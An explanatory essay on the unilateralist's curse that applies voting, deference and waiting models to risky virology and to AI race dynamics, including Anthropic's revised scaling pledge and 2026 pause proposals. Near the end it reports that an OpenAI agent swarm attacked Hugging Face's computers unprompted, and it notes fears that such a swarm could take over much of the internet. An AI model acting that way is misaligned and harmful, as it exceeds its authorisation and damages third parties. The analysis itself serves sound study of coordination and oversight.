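Auctions are the best place to look for evidence, because the winner's curse calls for the same inference and the losses are easy to measure. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reported auctions in which business students in Boston bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students did not know this, and their estimates averaged $5.13. But the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average. A group can therefore be too pessimistic on average and still act on an estimate that is much too optimistic, because the highest bidder wins.

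People have made the same mistake with far more at stake. Chen and colleagues recount that in 1971 three petroleum engineers noticed that oil companies were earning unexpectedly little from the drilling rights they had won at auction, and blamed the companies for ignoring what winning implied. Other researchers found signs of the winner's curse in the markets for book rights and baseball players. In laboratory experiments it has appeared in several kinds of auction and with different numbers of bidders, and winners often lost money rather than just earning less. When Avery and Kagel had people play the wallet game, most of the behaviour was close to Alice's first, naive bid.

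Auctions differ from decisions about dangerous technology in ways that could make the error larger or smaller. The wish to beat rivals may lead bidders to overbid, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since buyers in the company-buying game described earlier made the same mistake without any rivals. Scientists who race to publish first also have rivals. Bidders stand to gain from the purchase, which can tempt them to overreach in a way that a party who wants only the common good is not.

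Chen and colleagues adopt a model by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which people may make the correction only in part. People in the model predict correctly how often others will act, but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. The size of this error is χ, which ranges from 0, for a person who draws the full inference, to 1, for a person who draws none of it. When two parties are deciding on an initiative, χ = 1 gives a threshold of zero, which is the plain unilateralist's curse, and an initiative worth −1 has a 29.2 per cent chance of going ahead. At χ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.3 and the chance falls to 18.6 per cent, so even a partial correction is worth making.

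Firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses, but a laboratory that published something harmful might never find out, and one that wrongly held back would get no feedback at all. Reading about the problem is a poor substitute for feedback. Cowen and Hanson observed that academics who learned the theory of disagreement kept disagreeing as often as before, and several said that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest.

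Self-deception makes private reflection even less reliable, because a researcher who asks herself whether she is being too hopeful relies on the same judgement that made her hopeful. Cowen and Hanson list possible warning signs, such as having a stake in the answer, strong emotion, and unwillingness to consider opposing arguments. They also warn that people who want to justify a disagreement will pick whichever signs count against their opponents.

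Much of the danger remains even when most parties correct their judgement properly. If three of four parties act only on readings above 1 and the fourth acts on any reading above zero, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent if all four use the threshold of 1. Even if the three careful parties never acted, the chance would still be 15.9 per cent, because the fourth can go ahead without them.

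## Leaving the decision to a group or an institution

That fourth party would stop being a danger if it agreed to let someone else decide. It could keep its opinion of the initiative, as long as it no longer treated that opinion as enough reason to act.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule for such cases, the principle of conformity. Under it, anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". "Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how the initiative will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, it could be expected to remove any surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause.

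The principle sets a target but doesn't prescribe how to meet it. Parties can share what they know or raise their own thresholds for acting. If they still disagree after talking, or cannot do the calculations, they can keep their own beliefs but let the group decide, which is called deference in action. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Keeping one's belief is also useful to the group, because a member who complies while disagreeing can still vote honestly and tell the others they are wrong. The principle also does not oblige anyone to help. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he stopped working on the bomb but did not prevent his colleagues from finishing it.

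People with different moral theories can accept such a rule for different reasons. Some philosophers hold that an act is right when it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. For them, a scientist who breaks a good rule of deference does wrong even if her release turns out well. Others will see the rule as a practical aid for people who want to serve the common good and know that their estimates may be mistaken.

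### Ways for a group to decide

The simplest method is to let one member decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting only the tallest party act. Height is unrelated to optimism, so the tallest party's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. When any party may act, the highest estimate determines the outcome. With five parties and the same errors as before, the tallest will wrongly approve an initiative worth −1 in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 57.8 per cent when any of the five can act. But the rule ignores what the other four know, and hardly anyone would accept it.

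People are more likely to accept laws and customs that they already follow. Early this century, two published studies raised fears that they could help somebody make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for such material and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. No law required this, but it may have reduced the risk that one journal would publish dangerous work that the others would have held back.

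National laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Make Sunsets, for example, could move its balloon launches from Mexico to the United States. An institution may also be biased, in which case deferring to it spreads that bias to everyone.

If no suitable law or custom exists, the parties can hold a majority vote and abide by the result. With five parties, an initiative needs three votes. Each party wrongly approves an initiative worth −1 with probability p = 0.159, so the chance that at least three do is

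10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.031

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five parties are wrong, and the first makes up nearly all of the total. The harmful initiative therefore passes 3.1 per cent of the time and, by symmetry, a good one worth +1 passes 96.9 per cent of the time. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so a wildly optimistic party has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one.

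| Rule for five parties | Chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any party may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One designated party decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each party acts only on a reading above 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42.2% |

The best private threshold for five parties is 1.13 when good and bad initiatives are equally common. Voting does better than private correction on both counts, but the parties must be able to find one another and communicate.

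If the parties cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority in favour. This rule restrains a party only if it has evidence of what the others think beyond its own reading, such as the fact that none of them has acted. If a party knows only its own reading, and that reading is favourable, it has evidence that the initiative is good and that the others' readings are probably favourable too. It therefore expects to win the vote and goes ahead, as it would have done without the rule. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how many others share their views, but they think the rule will still help if the keenest parties realise they are unusually optimistic.

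Much of the danger remains even when the guesses are fairly good, because each party makes its own guess. Suppose a real vote would go against the initiative, and each of the five parties has a 90 per cent chance of predicting that correctly. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one wrongly expects the vote to pass and goes ahead.

### When the voters share their errors

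The 3.1 per cent figure also assumes that the parties' errors are independent. If all five make the same error, a vote is no more accurate than one party's judgement. If half the variance in each party's error is shared, the majority approves the harmful initiative 10.6 per cent of the time.

Adding voters helps only up to a point, because voting does not cancel out errors that the voters share. If half the variance in their errors is shared, even an enormous electorate would approve the initiative 7.9 per cent of the time. A group of virologists would therefore gain more reliability from adding a few members with different training than from adding another hundred virologists.

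### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' rule gives a vote to every party that could carry out the initiative. These parties are often easy to identify, and the group needs them to hold back. But in the earlier example of twenty laboratories, the only voters would be the three that learned to make the dangerous virus, and all three favour using it. If all twenty voted, the chance of a majority in favour would be less than one in ten thousand.

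A vote among everyone competent to judge would include the other seventeen, but somebody has to decide who is competent. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have proposed three questions to ask before a dangerous experiment: whether it addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether a group with appropriate expertise has weighed the benefits and risks, and whether the risks can be minimised. In June 2026 they applied these questions to mirror organisms and concluded that nobody should make them. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly essays criticising risky research, applies the same questions to the ferret flu experiments. He says Imperiale and Casadevall have been fierce supporters of such work, but he finds that it fails their test. A panel chosen by either side would probably confirm that side's view.

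There is also a moral argument for including everyone the initiative would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three parties able to act favour the initiative, but almost all of the millions of people affected think it would do harm. It seems wrong for two parties to overrule millions, even if the two are better informed.

A large electorate is accurate only if its members are right more often than not. If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If a widespread misunderstanding lowers each person's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time.

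Bostrom and colleagues also consider a party that wants to vote but will ignore the result. In their example, four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom, and because exclusion might encourage it to cooperate.

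In the standard example, excluding the fifth nation from the vote does not change how often the initiative goes ahead. If the fifth nation is in favour, it acts whatever the result. If it is against, three of the other four have to approve, with or without its vote (counting a tie as a rejection). An initiative worth −1 goes ahead 17 per cent of the time whether or not the fifth nation votes, so the decision to exclude it depends on fairness and incentives. Holding a vote is still worthwhile even if one nation ignores it, because without a vote the chance would be 57.8 per cent.

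### The case for public control

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, thinks the public should decide whether risky science goes ahead. In the Undark podcast *Risky Science and Public Consent*, she says that scientists mostly make these decisions themselves, and that their good sense and moral feeling are not enough when everyone bears the risk. She dislikes referendums because people often vote without knowing what the issue is. She would prefer to choose citizens at random, as courts choose jurors, and pay them to hear experts, discuss the question and vote. If an experiment might affect the whole planet, hundreds could meet in a national convention.

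Pamuk has also proposed a "science court", in which scientists who disagree would argue before a jury of citizens. She thinks such bodies should be able to ban research, because the benefits of science as a whole do not give anyone an unlimited right to inquire.

Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, would give the public a smaller part. She thinks people should say how much they value a benefit and how much risk they will tolerate, then leave the assessment of each technology to experts appointed by elected governments. After her talks, people have told her they feared that the bite of a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into mosquitoes. Pamuk replied that such fears are a reason to explain the science better, and that people would be frightened and trust scientists even less if a government released the mosquitoes over their objections.

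Their positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Neither wants a public vote on whether to approve a particular drug, and Pamuk is most interested in large questions, such as whether to cool the planet or alter genes that children will inherit. These depend heavily on values, over which experts have no special authority. But a jury would have to rely on experts to determine a laboratory's infection rate.

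Random selection would also avoid giving the decision to the people who have already invested in a technology. But if all the members of a jury of several hundred heard the same two experts, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so their judgements of the risk would not be independent. Using several smaller juries, each hearing different experts, would make it clearer how much the verdict depended on who had testified.

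Charo suggests that insurers can act as a check too, since they have money at stake and can stop a project by refusing to cover it. This is promising for ordinary accidents but less so for a pandemic, because no university could pay for the damage, and public universities often have legal immunity.

American practice is closer to Charo's view than to Pamuk's, because the public can advise an agency but the agency makes the decision. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, held six regional listening sessions before drafting a new biosafety policy to replace its old rules on recombinant DNA. In August, NIH (2026) invited comments on the draft until 19 October.

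### The American review of ferret flu

The US government has repeatedly had to decide what to do about experiments like those on ferret flu. In 2011 it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the two papers before publication. That December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to print the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice, but both journals delayed publication.

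In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers. It unanimously supported publishing the paper from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified how dangerous the viruses were to ferrets, and the board had heard more about how the results might help people watch for dangerous strains in nature. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

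The delay was useful because it gave the board time to get information and change its mind. But the viruses already existed when the board reviewed the papers. The review could affect who learned how to make them, though it came too late to prevent an accident during the original experiments.

The officials who had funded the work also defended it publicly early on. On 30 December 2011, three senior NIH scientists, including the agency's director, published "A flu risk worth taking" in the *Washington Post*. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson argues that virologists could not speak freely after that, and that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits beforehand. He overstates the silence, since Lipsitch and others criticised the experiments openly. Still, a virologist who depended on NIH grants had a reason to keep any doubts private, and opinions given under such pressure are not independent.

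The government next intervened in October 2014 with the funding pause, which lasted until December 2017. After that, the government reviewed proposals for the most dangerous experiments case by case. As NIH explained to applicants, under a broader policy issued in 2024, researchers judged whether their own project might need extra review, then worked with a committee at their institution to classify it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy and suspended federal funding for what his order called "dangerous gain-of-function research".

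The United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier rules with a policy dated 20 July. The policy prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and takes it to rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

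Research that only might have one of these outcomes can still be funded after review. The scientist assesses the proposal first, then a committee of at least five people at her institution analyses the risks and benefits. A single independent body serving the whole government then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Previously the agencies reviewed such projects themselves, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. The independent body is an improvement because an agency that wants to support a project is poorly placed to judge it.

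Each additional stage can also stop good research. If four reviewers each approve a good project with probability 84.1 per cent, and their errors are independent, only half of the good projects will get through. About 0.06 per cent of harmful projects will too, but only counting those that enter the process. A scientist who sincerely thinks her work is harmless will declare this at the start, and the most optimistic scientists are the most likely to do so. The funding agency checks her declaration, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. The rest are not audited, so much depends on how carefully the agencies check them.

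Microbiologists have criticised the policy for covering too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than ban research that could help detect and treat disease. Huxiu reports that Gronvall expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general, and that even Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects officials suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

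The government gave itself until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent body. Agencies have until mid-November to issue their guidance, although another passage of the same document gives the deadline as January. Suspended projects stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive such money must report dangerous research that others fund, but those that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes, the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the country would require further legislation. The policy probably would not have prevented a Canadian laboratory from rebuilding horsepox with a company's funding.

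Under American rules, ferret flu research was eligible for funding in 2011, on hold in 2015, open to special review in 2018 and ineligible in 2026. The evidence about the risk changed much less than the rules did. Deferring to the rules is still useful because it stops each laboratory from deciding for itself. But the rules are only another estimate, influenced by politics as well as evidence.

### Where institutions are weakest

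Armstrong is more confident about institutions in general. Many cities could afford to cool the planet, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries are used to negotiating such things until the powerful ones at least grudgingly agree. As they negotiate, they share information and compare estimates, which weakens the curse even though nobody designed the process for that purpose.

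He also points out that some institutions make good use of people's errors. Most entrepreneurs probably overrate their ideas, and each would benefit from keeping that in mind, but everyone gains if they try, because a few turn out to be right. A court likewise needs two partisan lawyers, rather than impartial ones, and a procedure for deciding between them.

Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies because institutions learn mostly from past problems. Flu researchers answered their critics with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. These responses may be adequate for ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for work that might start a pandemic. The later history of the American rules supports Armstrong, since the government usually tightened them after a controversy began.

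Armstrong thinks a small company releasing a new technology has less need to worry about the curse, because a government can usually correct a mistake by restricting the product later. A very large technology company can reach so many people at once that its product may become too popular to restrict, so it should examine its own optimism more carefully before release. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example that combines all three weaknesses. In such areas, the lack of a law against an initiative does not mean that anyone has judged it safe.

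### When refusing to defer is defensible

Sometimes an institution gives a clear answer, but one of its members is convinced that the answer is wrong. Writing about whistleblowing in the 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee may go public about a dangerous product if it threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried every channel inside the organisation. He thought she had a duty to go public only if she also had evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that doing so would prevent the harm.

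De George was thinking of employees who expose a danger. A scientist who publishes a way to make a virus deadlier may create one, so she needs a stronger case than they do. She could offer four reasons, each of which can be good but is open to abuse: she knows something the group does not, the group has an interest in silence, her act is reversible, or she has exhausted the alternatives.

Knowing more than the others can justify dissent even in the simple model. A party whose errors are half the usual size will mistake an initiative worth −1 for a good one only 2.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five ordinary parties would. But she should first give the group her evidence and let it decide again. Her case for acting alone is strong only if she cannot share the evidence safely or the others refuse to look at it.

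This reason is easy to abuse because most people think they judge better than their colleagues. If all five parties believe that their own errors are half the usual size, and all are mistaken, the chance of harmful action returns to 57.8 per cent. If the evidence is secret, the group cannot check the claim. A dissenter who is serious about the claim can show the evidence to one outsider whom the group also trusts.

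A dissenter has less reason to defer to a group that has an interest in silence, because the group's vote may no longer be an estimate of the common good. This was a large part of the case for Ellsberg's leak. But almost any opponent has some interest. Virologists want grants and their critics want attention, so each side could use this reason to ignore the other. The dissenter should ask whether the group's interest is strong enough to explain its decision, and then examine her own interests just as severely. For example, an entrepreneur who accuses climate scientists of protecting their careers should also ask whether the credits he hopes to sell are affecting his own judgment.

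Being wrong does less harm when the act can be reversed. A hospital doctor who tries a new routine against her colleagues' advice can stop if patients get worse. For the same reason, a lone veto is often easier to defend than a lone release. But people tend to call an act reversible when they mean that it is small. Austin's release of rabbits was small, but it soon became irreversible. A claim that an act is reversible is credible if the party can say who would undo it, what sign of harm would prompt them, and how long they would have. Publishing a dangerous method fails this test because no one can undo it.

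De George's requirement to try other channels first gives the group a chance to correct itself and the dissenter a chance to find out that she is wrong. A party can satisfy it in name only, by asking for permission a day before the release or by going from one committee to the next until one agrees. Institutions can abuse it too, by never finishing a review. Nobody can then claim to have exhausted the channels, and the group gains a veto without having to defend it. Deadlines protect both sides. Under the new American policy, the independent body should give its recommendation within 90 days, though only "to the extent practicable".

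The reasons support one another, and a dissenter with only one of them usually has a weak case. The most important is that the act is reversible, because a dissenter who turns out to be wrong can then stop. An act that is irreversible and could kill many people is no safer when the group has selfish motives or when the dissenter has already asked every committee.

Anyone who applies these tests to her own conduct is also relying on a private estimate, so the curse can return. Suppose twenty people each wrongly want to override a group, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding that the tests allow it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 88 per cent. If each must also convince an outsider who has nothing to gain and who independently makes the same mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

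## Holding back when others may go ahead

A party that decides against an initiative, or accepts a group's decision against it, controls only its own conduct, and others may still go ahead. Whether holding back does any good therefore depends on what the others do and whether the party's restraint influences them.

### Refusing, delaying and making conditions

A party can refuse ever to carry out the initiative, as the biologists who might have made mirror cells have agreed to do. Refusing works best when few others are able or willing to act. A party can also delay for a set time or until it has learned something, as biologists did with some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Or it can go in stages, as OpenAI did when it released a small GPT-2 before the full one, though a stage is useful only if the party can still stop there.

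A company that fears being overtaken can make its restraint conditional, but the wording matters. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all continue without breaking their promises. To avoid this, each can promise to stop now and resume only if a rival goes ahead. Under either promise, each company needs a way to see what the others are doing.

A promise that takes effect only if everybody joins also gives each company a veto over the pause. If five companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five join and a 74 per cent chance that at least four do. A pause that needs only four of them is therefore much easier to start.

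### What waiting is worth

In an example with invented numbers, acting now brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.05, for an average gain of 4.5. Waiting reduces the result by 1 but reveals whether acting would bring the gain or the loss. The party then acts only if it would gain, so waiting yields an average of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. This is nearly twice as much as acting now, even though the initiative was very probably a good one.

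Now suppose that a rival acts during the wait with probability r, with the same consequences for everyone. In that case the party gets the average of 4.5 less the 1 it spent on waiting. Its expected result is

3.5r + 8.5(1 − r) = 8.5 − 5r

This is better than 4.5 as long as r is below 0.8, so a party that thinks a rival will probably act first should still wait, unless it is very sure. But r is the chance that at least one rival acts, so it grows with the number of rivals. With ten rivals who each have an independent 15 per cent chance of acting, r is just over 0.8.

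The example flatters waiting by assuming that the truth always comes out and that the delay costs little. Let d be the chance that the wait would expose a coming disaster in time, and c the cost of waiting. Waiting is then better when

c < 5d(1 − r)

The 5 is the average loss from disaster (0.05 × 100). If waiting would expose only half of all disasters, and a rival has a 50 per cent chance of acting, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay loses no more than 1.25. Waiting has no benefit if nobody would learn anything from it.

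The case for waiting is weaker when the rival is less careful. Suppose the rival's haste raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 10 per cent, making its action worth −1 on average. Waiting is then worth 8.5 − 10.5r, which is better than acting only if r is below about 0.38. If the rival's chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.19.

These lower limits assume that acting first keeps the rival from acting at all, which is often untrue. If the rival is just as likely to go ahead either way, a party faces the same danger from the rival whether it acts or waits. Acting now is then worth 4.5 − 5.5r when the rival's chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and the limit on r goes back to 0.8. So a party that wants to hurry because its rival is reckless has to explain how hurrying will stop the rival.

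### "Somebody worse will do it anyway"

Joliot's group published in 1939 partly because they believed everyone would soon know their results anyway. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses a general version of this belief, which Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. The conjecture may well be true, but "eventually" can be a long time. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and most of it wasn't built until 1991. Anyone who uses the conjecture to justify acting now also has to show that someone else would act soon.

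The replacement argument is that someone else would go ahead anyway and do it worse. It is sound if a particular rival would act soon, going first would displace the rival's version or make it safer, and this gain outweighs any harm from the technology arriving earlier. A careful laboratory may meet all three conditions if it knows that a careless one is weeks from releasing the same product.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if a careful company develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. RogerDearnaley concludes from these numbers that stopping alone would be a bad bet for the careful company.

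That is right if the careful company is certain to win once it joins the race. If it has only a one in three chance of winning, joining raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. If joining also makes the others hurry, so that the chance of a good outcome if one of them wins drops to 50 per cent, the overall chance is back at 60 per cent, the same as if the company had stayed out.

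Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes his strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices, these attract good recruits, and its competitors copy the practices to keep up. He denies that his strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices, and that even the best practices are still woefully inadequate. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast and how careful the others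 would have been without Anthropic.

Every company can believe the replacement argument at the same time. Each knows its own good intentions but sees mainly its rivals' products and ambition. Its managers, like most people, are also likely to overrate their own judgement. If three companies all join the race to keep out somebody worse, each believing it is the most careful of the three, at least two are mistaken.

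The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If two parties face the choice in the example and want only the common good, each prefers to wait if the other waits. But if each expects the other to act, both act. A private reward for going first makes the problem worse. In the last two columns below, whoever acts first also wins a market worth 10 to itself if the initiative turns out well. Parties who act at the same time have equal chances of winning it.

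| Choice | Other waits | Other acts | Other waits, with a market to win | Other acts, with a market to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.25 | 3.5 |
| Act now | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 9.25 |

If the parties only fear each other and have no market to compete for, a credible promise to wait is enough, because a party that expects the other to wait has no reason to act first. When they are competing for a market, each does better by acting now whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited, so they need someone to enforce the agreement.

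### How rivalry wears down precautions

Besides acting or waiting, a developer can go ahead with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

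A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, a loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

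s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as µ grows, because a larger µ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

The results differ when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team looks only at its lead over the second. With a lead of Δ, it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the lead is larger than e. A leader with a close rival takes few precautions. These are the chances of disaster when µ is 2:

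| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every column. Ignorance of everyone's capability is always safest in this model, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is seldom a weak team that took risks. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

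Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. All the teams in their model judge the danger correctly, so the disasters come from rivalry alone. Honest disagreement would make things worse, because a team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than the others, which makes it more likely to win.

The finding about knowledge is easy to misapply because it concerns only knowledge of how capable the teams are. In the model, a team can already work out how careful its rivals will be, which real companies cannot do. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was keeping its promises would reduce mistrust, while a public ranking of whose model was ahead might only show the leader how close the others were.

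### The costs and the record of restraint

Delaying a technology harms the people who would have benefited from it, and they are often impossible to identify. Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In 2020, some scientists wanted to test COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by a month or more and saved many thousands of lives. Regulators and researchers kept to slower trials. Regulators get blamed when they approve something harmful, but hardly anyone notices when they delay something good, so institutions have some reason to wait too long.

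Restraint can also prevent people from learning what they were waiting to find out. Opponents of small experiments in cooling the planet argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. In the formula, a ban on research brings d close to zero while the loss c keeps growing.

A careful developer that stops work altogether also stops building defences. Amodei thinks well-built AI systems will be among the best tools against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. For this reason Sandberg defends what he and others call differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. He points out that vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. By this reasoning,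 a delay is most useful if work on defences continues in the meantime.

People have held technologies back before, with mixed results. In 1995 a United Nations conference agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. The Red Cross called it the first such advance ban since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets. A 1977 treaty prohibits changing the weather as a weapon, which nobody has yet made militarily useful. Most countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but hardly anyone wanted to do it.

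Other attempts failed. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but encryption software spread across borders too easily. When the government restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, private funders and some American states paid for the research instead. Some bans had little to do with danger. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry had lobbied for the ban.

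Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examines worked perfectly, but an imperfect ban may still delay a technology for years, as the controls on nuclear materials have done even though the basic secrets got out.

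The most advanced AI has something from each list. Training it requires enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But demand is huge, several companies and at least two governments are competing, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it like any other file. Training also gets cheaper, as the history of GPT-2 showed. It is therefore possible to monitor a slowdown at the frontier, but a slowdown would not keep any particular ability rare for long.

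### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

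Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that the company had moved away from "hard commitments", and he expected the change to upset people. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original pledge was therefore already partly conditional, though many people had thought it was unconditional.

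The earlier calculation partly supports the new version. A company with no lead can be nearly certain that somebody else will act while it waits, so waiting is worth little. But the new version also resembles the behavior of the leading team in the race model, which takes precautions in proportion to its lead. A pledge that lapses when competitors are close gives no protection in the most dangerous part of a race. It also gives those competitors less reason to hold back, since they can no longer count on Anthropic to do so.

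### The pauses of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. His essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name, in which employees of the leading AI companies had supported the same cause.

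He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have been of little use. Current models show in detail how AI can go wrong, and he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the illustration, he believes d used to be close to zero and is now large.

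Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on what others do. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

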